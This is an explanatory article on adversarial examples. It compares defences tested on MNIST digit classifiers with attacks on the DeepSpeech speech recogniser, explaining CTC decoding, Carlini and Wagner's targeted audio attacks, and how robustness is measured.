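# Comparing defences on MNIST and on a speech recogniser: why robustness results on image benchmarks may not carry over to sequence models

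## MNIST classifiers, DeepSpeech and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the familiar cases, a change too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier return the wrong label. Researchers have proposed many defences, and first tested a good number of them on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Speech recognisers are also vulnerable. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed quiet noises that made DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose.

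Carlini and Wagner ended with a list of open questions, including which existing defences would work on audio. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a defence on anything but images. They thought this mattered because a neural network built to be robust should resist attack "on all domains, not just on images".

A defence that works only on images may still be worth having for images. But if a defence works on MNIST and fails on a speech recogniser, it is hard to tell why. MNIST may be so simple that results on it don't carry over to much else, including other images. The defence may depend on some property of pixel grids that waveforms lack. The difference in output may be the cause, since a recogniser returns a sentence and a digit classifier returns one label. Or the people who tested on speech may just have used a stronger attack. *Defending a Speech Recogniser against Adversarial Examples*,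 a poster by Cahill, Seigel and van Dalen of Cambridge University and Apple, describes a plan to run the same six defences on MNIST and DeepSpeech. Even a completed comparison would need some way to tell the four explanations apart, which requires a fairly detailed understanding of both systems.

### Attackers and what they know

Here x is the original input, C(x) is the model's output, and δ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to x. An untargeted attack needs only C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), while a targeted attack needs C(x + δ) = t, where t is an output the attacker chose in advance. Both have a limit on δ, often on the largest change to any one pixel or audio sample, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace the input.

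Both targeted and untargeted attacks are of interest for digit classifiers. For speech, Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as mostly uninteresting, because an error such as transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Work on speech therefore tends to focus on targeted attacks, which are harder.

A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters. Because a neural network is differentiable, the attacker can use gradients much as training does. Training computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel or audio sample slightly to bring the output closer to the target t. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats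 until the output is t or the attacker gives up. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and must either estimate the gradient from many queries or build the perturbation δ on another model and hope it also works on this one. The tendency of perturbations to work across models is called transferability.

An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence, not only the model, and builds the attack to beat it. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) tests such an attack on DeepSpeech, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system. The defence is a detector, which flags suspicious recordings but does not try to transcribe them correctly. It runs DeepSpeech 50 times on the same recording with dropout on, so that each run disables a different random selection of the network's units. The transcripts of an ordinary recording are much the same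 each time, while those of an adversarial one tend to become garbled, because the attacker tuned δ against the full network. An attacker who knows about the detector can also tune δ against the network with dropout on, by adding a second loss term. The paper reports that this attack's success fell sharply once the attacker's dropout rate went above 0.05, the rate used to train DeepSpeech, so it set the detector's rate at 0.1.

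That drop may mean that hardly any quiet δ survives a dropout rate of 0.1. Or many may survive, but the random switching made the gradients too erratic for this optimiser to find them. The failed attack alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The second possibility is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. Such a defence can score very well against a standard gradient attack and badly against an attacker who finds a way around the broken gradient. One of the six defences on the poster by Cahill and colleagues may be an example. It passes the input through a Weierstrass function, a curve that has no derivative at any point, on the reasoning that nobody can compute adversarial examples for a network without derivatives.

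That conclusion is too strong. MP3 compression also blocks an exact gradient, yet Carlini and Wagner still produced adversarial recordings that survived it. They computed gradients as if compression left the audio unchanged. They admit that individual steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps, though the perturbation had to be louder. A Weierstrass function is much more irregular than an MP3 encoder, so the same method might well fail on it. Even then, the defence would still have to withstand attacks that use no gradients.

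### An MNIST classifier

MNIST images are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 brightness values. US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students wrote the digits by hand. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

A classifier turns the 784 values into ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to one. The answer is the digit with the largest probability. An attacker only has to influence these ten numbers. To make a 7 read as a 3, the attacker raises the probability of 3 until it is the largest, which is guaranteed once it exceeds one half. Carlini and Wagner give this directness as the reason a suitable loss function is much easier to write for images than for speech.

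MNIST digits are also easy to classify. Good classifiers get about 99.7% of the test digits right, so nearly all errors under attack come from the attack itself. This makes the attack's effect easy to isolate, but it also means that a defence can look good on MNIST without being tested on a hard recognition problem.

### A four-second clip inside DeepSpeech

DeepSpeech began as Mozilla's implementation of a design from the Chinese company Baidu. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, replaced the many hand-built stages of older recognisers with a single network that learns from recordings and their transcripts. Baidu's network took spectrograms as input and processed each clip in both directions, whereas Mozilla's later documentation, *DeepSpeech Model*, describes a network that uses different input features and runs forward only. Papers that attack "DeepSpeech" therefore do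 not all attack quite the same network. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, for example, describes a bidirectional version. The page of Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* marks the project as discontinued, and the code has been read-only since 19 June 2025, so further versions are unlikely.

At 16,000 samples a second, a four-second clip consists of 64,000 signed 16-bit integers, each recording the air pressure at one instant. A white-box attacker who works on the file can change any of them.

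To extract features, DeepSpeech then cuts the waveform into windows that, with the defaults in Mozilla's *Command-line flags for the training scripts*, are 32 milliseconds long and start every 20 milliseconds. Each window holds 512 samples and overlaps the next by 192. This gives 50 frames a second, or about 200 for the clip. The slides *BerlinNLP* describe an earlier pipeline that used 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds with a stride of two, which also gave 50 steps a second.

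For each frame, the software computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short vector that summarises which frequencies are strong. In outline, it first measures the power at each frequency in the window. It then adds up the power in bands spaced evenly on the mel scale, which approximates human hearing better than hertz does and gives more detail to low frequencies than to high ones. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's total and applies a cosine transform to the results. The first few coefficients describe the overall shape of the spectrum, which carries most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another. OpenVINO's *mozilla-deepspeech-0.6.1*, the documentation for one release of the model, gives 26 coefficients per frame, which reduces the 64,000 samples to about 5,200 numbers.

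Feature extraction discards much of the audio signal, including the phase of the sound waves, so different waveforms can produce the same features. It is also strongly non-linear. An attacker who wants to change the waveform, not just the features, has to compute gradients back through the whole step. Carlini and Wagner did this after earlier work had found it difficult.

The 200 frames then enter the network. The first layer takes each frame with the nine frames on either side of it, for a total of 19 frames, or 494 numbers. Three ordinary layers, each 2,048 units wide by default, process every time step separately. The fourth layer is recurrent. It carries a state forward from one frame to the next, so its output at frame 150 depends on all the frames before it. A fifth layer follows, and then an output layer gives a probability to every symbol in the alphabet. Carlini and Wagner count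 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a special "blank". Mozilla's documentation adds an apostrophe, and OpenVINO accordingly lists 29 outputs per frame. With 28 symbols, the network outputs about 200 probability distributions for the clip, or 5,600 numbers.

A change to one audio sample affects one or two windows. The nine-frame context spreads the change over as many as 20 time steps in the first layer, and the recurrent layer then passes it on to every later step. In a bidirectional version, the change also reaches earlier steps.

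### Connectionist temporal classification

The network's output still has to be turned into a transcript. Four seconds of speech might contain 50 characters spread over 200 frames, and the training data do not mark which character belongs to which frame. A fixed number of frames per character would not work, because people speak at different speeds. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced CTC, the method DeepSpeech uses to handle this problem. *CR-CTC* (2024) still lists CTC among the prominent methods in speech recognition, alongside the transducer, which extends it, and hybrids that combine it with an attention-based decoder.

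CTC works with alignments. An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame, and that symbol may be the blank, written ε, which stands for no character at all. Two rules, in this order, reduce an alignment to a transcript:

1. Merge every run of identical symbols into a single symbol.
2. Delete the blanks.

Carlini and Wagner give the example a a b ε ε b. Merging repeated symbols turns it into a b ε b, and deleting the blanks leaves a b b. The order matters because deleting the blanks first would put the two b's side by side, and they would merge. CTC uses blanks this way to keep doubled letters. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, notes that an alignment for "hello" must have a blank between the two l's, or it reduces to "helo".

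Let pₜ(k) be the probability that the network gives to symbol k in frame t, and let π be an alignment with symbol πₜ in frame t. The probability of the alignment is the product over all frames:

P(π) = ∏ₜ pₜ(πₜ)

Many alignments reduce to the same transcript w. The probability of the transcript is the sum over all of them:

P(w) = Σ P(π), over every π that reduces to w

The CTC loss, which training tries to make small for the correct transcript, is the negative logarithm of that sum:

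L(w) = −log P(w)

The product in the first formula relies on the assumption that the symbols in different frames are independent given the input. Hannun illustrates this limitation with a recording of someone saying "triple A", for which both "triple A" and "AAA" are acceptable transcripts. If the first letter is A, the next should be A as well, but CTC cannot make the second choice depend on the first. Any coherence in the output must come from the underlying recurrent network or a separate language model.

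The sum has one term per alignment, and a transcript of U characters without doubled letters has (T + U choose T − U) alignments over T frames. Hannun puts this at about 10⁴⁰ for 50 characters in 100 frames, and the same formula gives roughly 6 × 10⁷¹ for 50 characters in the 200 frames of the four-second clip.

Dynamic programming makes the sum manageable. The algorithm places a blank before, after and between all the characters of the transcript, which gives 101 positions for 50 characters. For each frame and position, it stores the total probability of all partial alignments that are at that position in that frame. To compute each number, it adds two or three numbers from the previous frame, since an alignment can stay where it is, move on by one position, or jump over a blank between two different letters. It then multiplies the result by the probability of the current symbol. For the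 clip, this takes about 20,000 stored numbers. The calculation consists only of sums and products, so it has a gradient. Training needs that gradient, and an attacker can also use it by replacing the correct transcript with the target phrase.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

In principle, the recogniser should return the transcript w with the largest P(w). There are too many transcripts to compare them all, so practical systems approximate this search in one of two ways.

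Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives the most probable alignment, and then reduces that alignment with the two rules. Beam search moves through the frames with a limited list of candidate transcripts. At each frame it extends every candidate by each possible symbol, adds the probabilities of alignments that give the same text, and keeps only the best candidates.

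The two can disagree even with only two frames. Suppose "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has probability 0.6 in each frame. There are four alignments.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.16 | a |
| a | ε | 0.24 | a |
| ε | a | 0.24 | a |
| ε | ε | 0.36 | (empty) |

Greedy decoding picks the blank twice and returns an empty transcript, which has probability 0.36. The transcript "a" is more likely, with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. A beam search that keeps two candidates finds it. After the first frame, the empty transcript has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4, and after the second they have 0.36 and 0.64. A beam search that keeps only one candidate would drop "a" after the first frame and return an empty transcript, as greedy decoding does.

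Whether an attack counts as successful can therefore depend on the decoder. If an attacker produced these two frames to make the recogniser return "a", the attack would succeed under beam search and fail under greedy decoding, although the waveform and every probability are the same. If the attacker wanted silence, it would fail under beam search and succeed under greedy decoding. Silence is a realistic goal, since Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe spoken phrases as nothing. The loss does not determine success either. It is −ln 0.64, about 0.45, for "a" and about 1.02 for the empty transcript, so "a" has a much lower loss, but greedy decoding still returns nothing. On MNIST, a classifier that gives a label probability 0.64 returns that label.

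Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only when the transcript matches the target exactly. One version of their attack, tuned for greedy decoding, succeeded with quieter perturbations than the general version. Under beam search, its transcripts often failed to match the target but were closer to it than to the original phrase. Scoring these near misses depends partly on error rates, the usual measure of how far one transcript is from another. The decoder people use also matters. According to Mozilla's *CTC beam search decoder*, DeepSpeech uses beam search even when the user supplies no language model, and the training scripts set the default beam at 1,024 candidates. A success rate measured under greedy decoding therefore applies to a configuration that the released engine does not use by default.

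A language model complicates things further. Hannun and colleagues choose the transcript that maximises

Q(w) = log P(w) + α log P_lm(w) + β × (number of words in w)

where P_lm(w) is the probability of the word sequence according to a model of English text, and α and β are weights that they set by cross-validation. In one of their examples this turns the network's "bostin" into "boston". The same pull acts on an attacker's target. It presumably helps if the target is a fluent sentence and hinders if it is a string of unlikely words. A researcher could even mistake this for robustness, by changing the decoder or the language model after the attacker has finished and then counting the broken transcripts as a success for the defence. An adaptive attacker would aim at the new decoder from the start.

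### Differences that could matter to a defence

| | MNIST classifier | DeepSpeech on a four-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Values an attacker can change | 784 | 64,000 |
| Features between input and network | none needed | 26 MFCCs in each of about 200 frames |
| Probabilities at the output | 10 | about 5,600 |
| Possible answers | 10 | more than 10²⁸⁰ |
| Step from probabilities to answer | take the largest | greedy decoding or beam search |

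Input size is the simplest of these differences. The clip has about 82 times as many values as a digit. If an attacker can change each input to a network unit by at most e, the unit's weighted sum can change by up to e times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so more inputs generally allow a larger change. Large inputs are hardly unique to speech, though. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, over twice as many as the clip. A defence that fails only because the input is large should therefore fail on photographs too, which researchers can check without a speech recogniser.

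Speech recognisers differ from most image classifiers in their feature extraction, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. On images, a single step along the gradient is often enough to produce an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner found that single steps could cause errors in DeepSpeech but could not produce a chosen phrase, which they attributed to the non-linearity of the MFCC calculation and the many rounds of the recurrent layer. Their iterative attack succeeded on the same system. Someone who tested an MNIST defence on DeepSpeech against a single-step targeted attack might therefore report excellent robustness, even though the undefended recogniser already resisted that attack.

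The dependence between frames could help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who wants to change one word has to avoid changing the words around it, and the recurrent layer makes such unwanted changes likely. But it also gives the attacker more places from which to influence any given character. A defender can transcribe parts of a recording separately and compare the results with the transcript of the whole, a check that a single digit does not offer.

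The two tasks also differ in the number of possible outputs. A digit has nine wrong labels, and a researcher can try all of them as targets. For the clip, there are 27 × 26¹⁹⁹, or about 10²⁸³, transcripts of exactly 200 characters with no doubled letter. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, so researchers can only measure success rates for speech on a sample of targets. Carlini and Wagner drew ten wrong transcripts at random for each of 100 recordings. A researcher who instead uses one fixed command, or only phrases that sound like the original, is measuring success on a different kind of target.

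The form of a model's output can also make it impossible to apply a defence unchanged. Feinman and colleagues built a dropout detector for images that ran a classifier repeatedly with dropout and measured how widely the output vectors scattered around their mean. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* explains why this method does not apply directly to CTC. The output length depends on the length of the recording, and the final transcripts differ in length from run to run, so 50 transcripts cannot be averaged. The paper therefore measured the distance between two transcripts by the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, and replaced the mean with the transcript that had the smallest total distance to the rest. As a baseline, it kept a more literal adaptation of the image method, which joins all the frame probabilities into one long vector.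 The transcript-based version gave the best results against attacks of Carlini and Wagner's type, including the one tuned to survive dropout. Because the detector had to be redesigned for speech, its score on DeepSpeech is only indirect evidence about the original image detector.

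## How an image attack was rebuilt for DeepSpeech

Attacks also needed redesigning for speech, and early results made speech recognisers look unusually hard to fool. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) used one method against three kinds of network: a speech recogniser, a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph, and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They could largely choose the output for photographs, for example getting the joint-finding network to report a horizontal pose for a standing person. With speech, they caused many errors but could not reliably make the recogniser output a sentence of their choice, and they concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems.

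About six months later, Carlini and Wagner had an attack that made DeepSpeech return the chosen sentence every time. The two groups attacked different recognisers, so their results are not directly comparable. But much of the apparent robustness of speech recognisers in 2017 was probably due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

### What Houdini could and could not do

Houdini is a loss function. An attacker's usual choice is the loss that the model's developers trained it with, which for many recognisers is the CTC loss. People judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), though, which is the number of word edits that separate its output from the correct transcript, divided by length. Cisse and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that a worse CTC loss means a worse WER. The WER itself is no use for gradient descent, because it counts whole words and so changes in jumps. They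 therefore multiplied it by something smooth:

H = P(γ > g(y) − g(ŷ)) × WER(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the network's output, g is the network's score for a transcript, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, so H has a gradient. H is never larger than the WER, and it approaches the WER as the wrong transcript's score rises further above the correct one's. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target transcript.

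The recogniser was based on DeepSpeech 2, Baidu's successor to the design that Mozilla implemented. Its WER was 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 recordings in the test set. At the smallest perturbation they tried, attacks using the CTC loss raised the WER to 20%, and attacks using Houdini raised it to about 46%. One reviewer on NIPS's review page, *Houdini* (2017), remarked that the new loss was clearly better on speech but made no huge difference on the image tasks. The choice of loss may matter more for speech.

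Listeners could barely tell the adversarial clips from the originals. Cisse and colleagues played them both versions of a clip, then one of the two again, and asked which it was. About 100 people took part, with at least nine judging each of 100 clips. They answered correctly 53.73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The paper calls this difference statistically insignificant, which is doubtful. With 900 independent judgements, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, which puts 53.73% more than two standard errors above chance. The same NIPS reviewer heard a buzz in the sample files and suspected it came from converting the spectrogram back into a waveform, a step that is absent when an attack changes the waveform directly.

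The targeted results were much weaker. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier", and the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which is close to the target. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target.

The formula for H may be part of the reason. Its gradient contains the factor exp(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the network's scores for the target and for its current output. Cisse and colleagues note that this factor is close to 1 when the gap is small. But if the scores are log-probabilities, a phrase that sounds nothing like the recording could easily have a gap of 10, which makes the factor about 2 × 10⁻²². An attacker who uses only the sign of the gradient can still use a value this small, unless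 the computer rounds it to zero. The paper did not test whether this happened.

The success on street scenes also helps narrow down what made speech hard. A labelled street scene has a label for every pixel, so the size of the output cannot be the whole difficulty. But each pixel's label is read directly from that pixel's own probabilities, while a speech recogniser needs a decoder to produce its transcript.

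### The attack on images

Carlini and Wagner started from their own attack on image classifiers, which they had described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label t:

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

D measures the size of the change. Gradient descent cannot work with the condition as it stands, because the label stays the same over large regions and then switches abruptly. So the attack replaces the condition with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the label is t, and minimises a sum:

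D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much the attacker cares about reaching the target compared with keeping δ small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares seven versions of f and finds a factor of three between the best and the worst in the size of the resulting perturbation. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and the one that earlier papers had mostly suggested. The best used the logits Z, the scores that the network computes just before it converts them to probabilities:

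f = max(largest Zᵢ among the other labels − Zₜ, 0)

This f reaches zero as soon as the target's score equals the highest of the other scores. After that, raising the target's score does not reduce the sum, so the optimiser can reduce it only by shrinking δ.

### CTC loss as a substitute

Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss of the target phrase because no equally simple f exists for a recogniser. A function that is zero exactly when the decoder returns t would have to reproduce the decoder's search.

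Zero loss implies success, because the loss is zero only if the target transcript has probability 1. Every other transcript then has probability 0, so the decoder must return the target.

The reverse does not hold, because the target only has to be more probable than each other transcript. With two frames, beam search could choose "a" at a loss of 0.45. On a real recording, the loss of the chosen transcript can be far higher. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript was correct only when the loss was below 10. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which can still be the highest because the probability is spread over so many possible transcripts.

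The optimiser keeps lowering the loss after the transcript already matches the attacker's target, and it uses some of the perturbation to do so. The resulting recording is still adversarial, but the perturbation may be louder than necessary.

### Lowering the limit on loudness

Carlini and Wagner measure a perturbation by its relative loudness, the peak level of δ minus the peak level of the original recording:

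dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten, so at −20 dB the largest value in δ is a tenth of the largest value in the recording.

A peak is awkward to minimise by gradient descent. Suppose the two largest values in δ are 100 and 99. A penalty on the peak pushes down the 100 but does nothing to stop the 99 from growing. After the next step the second value may be the larger one, and the search can alternate between the two without making progress. The image attack had the same problem when it limited the largest change to any pixel. It solved this by penalising every value above a threshold, and multiplying that threshold by 0.9 each time all the values had dropped below it.

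The speech attack does something similar. It solves

minimise |δ|² + c · L(t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where L(t) is the CTC loss of the target, |δ|² is the sum of the squares of all the values in δ, and τ is a limit on loudness. The limit starts high enough for a solution to be easy to find. Whenever the optimiser finds one, the attacker lowers τ and continues from there, until no further solution turns up. The squared term acts on all the samples at once, so the search no longer oscillates between the loudest two.

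Carlini and Wagner adjusted the whole recording at once, whereas earlier researchers had built the audio for hidden voice commands one frame at a time. They allowed up to 5,000 steps. One adversarial recording took about an hour to make on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, or a few minutes each if they made ten in parallel.

### Results

The 100 recordings came from the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection. Pairing each with ten random targets gave 1,000 pairs. DeepSpeech could in principle output every target for a recording of that length, and an attack counted as a success only if the output matched the target exactly.

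All 1,000 attacks succeeded, and the perturbations had a mean loudness of −31 dB relative to the recordings. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. At −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the recording's. Loudness varied widely, with a 95% interval from −45 dB (0.6% of the recording's peak) to −15 dB (18%).

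The 100% success rate is less informative than it looks, because the attack had no fixed limit on loudness. For a difficult pair, the search could stop at a louder δ and still count as a success. Loudness is therefore the more useful measure when testing a defence.

It is also unclear how many of these perturbations a listener would notice. Unlike Cisse and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner reported no listening test and encouraged readers to play the files themselves. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) claims that anyone would recognise this version's output as altered, but cites no test either.

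Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, but longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects roughly cancelled out, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical significance. The target can be unrelated to the recording. Carlini's slides, *Security (and Privacy) in Machine Learning*, include a recording that DeepSpeech transcribed as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" and an adversarial version that it transcribed as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

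### Fixing the alignment

To get quieter perturbations, Carlini and Wagner went back to the idea behind their best image loss. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already returns "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change. But the CTC loss also falls when DeepSpeech gives the A a higher probability, so the optimiser also perturbs the audio to raise that probability.

The image loss would avoid this if the attacker knew which symbol each frame had to produce. CTC leaves that open, and trying every alignment would take far too long. So the attack runs in two stages. It first makes an adversarial recording with the CTC loss, as before, and reads off the most probable symbol in every frame. This gives one alignment that is known to work. The attack then keeps that alignment fixed and continues from the same δ with a new loss for each frame:

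Lᵢ = max(highest score among the other symbols − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would push the wanted symbol down. Its explanation and the image version both fit the order given here.)

The second stage also replaces the single constant c with a separate weight cᵢ for each symbol in the alignment. Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single c has to be large enough for the hardest one, and is then larger than necessary for all the rest. The quantity to minimise becomes

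|δ|² + Σ cᵢ · Lᵢ, with the same limit τ on loudness.

This brought the mean down from −31 dB to −38 dB, which reduces the peak by a factor of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner say that the choice of loss matters less here than on images, where they had found a factor of three or more.

However, the attack is only guaranteed to work against greedy decoding. The new loss makes the wanted symbol the most likely one in every frame, but the combined probability of other alignments can still favour a different phrase, which a beam search may find. Since the released DeepSpeech uses beam search by default, −31 dB is the fairer figure for the system people ran.

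### Dense transcripts, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner also tried three tasks that have no real counterpart on MNIST.

| Task | Mean relative loudness | Peak of δ relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Any phrase, fixed alignment, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Starting from music | −20 dB | 10% |
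| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

With 50 frames a second, a transcript can contain at most 50 characters per second. At that rate every frame has to produce its own character, so only one alignment is possible and the attacker can use the frame-by-frame loss from the start. The attack still worked at this rate, with a distortion of −18 dB.

For music, they took five-second classical clips without any speech and used phrases from Common Voice as targets. The attack took 20,000 steps of gradient descent, with a mean distortion of −20 dB.

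Silence was the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner counted a recording as silent if the most probable symbol in every frame was a blank or a space, so the attacker had two acceptable symbols to choose from in each frame. A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to hide any phrase they tried. They think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. The attacker can silence unwanted sounds in a long recording and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target, but has to create new characters in a short one.

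On the same recogniser, a targeted attack that produces a dense transcript uses a perturbation at least 27 dB louder than one that produces silence, a factor of more than 20 in peak amplitude. A defence that forces the attacker to add 10 dB could therefore make the dense-transcript attack very noisy and still leave the silence attack hard to hear.

### Why a single step fails

Many early tests of defences on images used a much cheaper attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and takes one step. For a targeted attack, the step is

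x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel or audio sample moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever reduces the loss for the target t. An untargeted attack instead moves each one in the direction that increases the loss for the correct label.

If the model is linear, no other perturbation with the same peak does more damage, and even a tiny ε can change the output a lot when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them. On MNIST, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, the step made a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the digits and a deeper network mislabel 89.4%.

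To see why FGSM could not produce a chosen phrase on DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner measured the target phrase's CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One line led to an adversarial recording found by their own attack, and the other went in the FGSM direction. The loss fell faster at first in the FGSM direction but soon levelled off, while on the other line it kept falling until the transcript matched the target. The gradient at the original recording predicts how the loss changes close to that recording, but the nearest adversarial recordings lie further away.

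They partly blame the recurrent layer, which is made of LSTM units in this version of DeepSpeech. But Goodfellow and colleagues list LSTMs among the designs that behave very linearly. Both may be right, since a unit that is nearly linear in one time step can be far from linear after 200.

The contrast with images is also less sharp than it looks, because the error rates of 99.9% and 89.4% count any wrong digit, whereas the attack on DeepSpeech had to produce one particular phrase. FGSM's single step is unreliable even on MNIST when it has to produce one particular digit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that it reached a randomly chosen wrong digit for only 42% of the images, and the most difficult digit for none of them, even though the attacker could pick the best ε for each image. An iterative version that takes many small steps succeeded every time for both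 kinds of target.

An attack on a digit classifier has to produce one label, but an attack on a speech recogniser has to get every character of a phrase right. If a single step got each character right with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, a 20-character phrase would come out exactly right about 12% of the time. So FGSM may fail on speech largely because the output has to match in so many places, and the non-linear input features may matter less than Carlini and Wagner suggest. Their plot of the loss does not settle this. Giving FGSM a target that differs from the original transcript in a single character could test it.

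MNIST is a questionable reference point for another reason. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is incomplete, because the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are large and easy to see, while those that fool deep networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, are far smaller.

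A defence tested on speech only with targeted FGSM has not been meaningfully tested. Untargeted FGSM is a little better as a test, though Carlini and Wagner found that optimisation-based attacks cause errors with less distortion. A simple precaution is to run the same attack on the undefended recogniser first. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

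### Attacking through noise and compression

Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to affect the transcripts of ordinary recordings was enough to stop the quietest adversarial recordings from being transcribed as the target phrase. This suggests that adding such noise to every recording before transcribing it would be an easy defence.

An attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed a method for this, called expectation over transformation, because adversarial images tended to stop working when someone photographed them from a new angle. The attacker chooses a range of random transformations r and maximises an average over them:

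E[log P(t | r(x′))] − λ · E[d(r(x′), r(x))]

The first average is high if the model gives the target a high probability after most of the transformations. The second keeps the altered input close to the original as the model receives it, and λ balances the two. The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, so at each step they draw some transformations at random and average the resulting gradients.

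Athalye and colleagues applied this to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotation, scaling, shifts, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier returned the chosen label for 96.4% of the transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes the method, and gives randomised defences as one reason to use it.

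Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation, which averages over random distortions, to make recordings that fooled DeepSpeech even after random noise was added at −30 dB. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the peak amplitude. That would raise the mean perturbation from −31 dB to about −21 dB. They also aimed for a more confident transcription, so the averaging may not account for all of the 10 dB.

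Averaging could also help explain why the attack on the dropout detector failed. If it failed only because randomly switching off units made the gradients erratic, averaging the gradients over many random selections of units at each step should steady them. If the attack still failed, it would be more plausible that few quiet perturbations exist.

MP3 compression needs a different method because it is not random. Carlini and Wagner treated compression as if it changed nothing, which is an example of the straight-through estimator. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the compressed audio and applies it to the uncompressed recording.

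Rounding shows why this can work. A function that rounds to the nearest integer is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. But over a longer distance, the rounded value rises at the same rate as the original number, so a slope of 1 is a good approximation. MP3 compression likewise returns audio close to its input. The estimate should work for other ways of cleaning a recording to the extent that they also keep the audio close to the original.

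To survive MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, which makes its peak between five and six times as high. Starting from −31 dB, this would give about −16 dB, where the perturbation's peak is 16% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for the noise or MP3 experiments and do not say how many recordings they used, so the increases for noise and MP3 are both rough figures. Neither method makes a recording robust in general, because an attacker prepares only for the transformations included in the calculation. None of the adversarial recordings in the paper still worked after being played through a loudspeaker. An attacker who knew about the noise or compression could still succeed, but needed a perturbation several times larger, which a listener would be more likely to notice.

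## Measuring robustness for digits and for speech

Tests on MNIST usually report robust accuracy, the share of digits that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed limit, often 0.3 of the range from black to white. Carlini and Wagner's test on DeepSpeech instead required the attack to succeed and measured the size of the perturbation, which averaged −31 dB. Converting one result into the other would require the success rate at every perturbation size, and "size" and "success" would still mean different things in the two tests.

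### Pixels, samples and decibels

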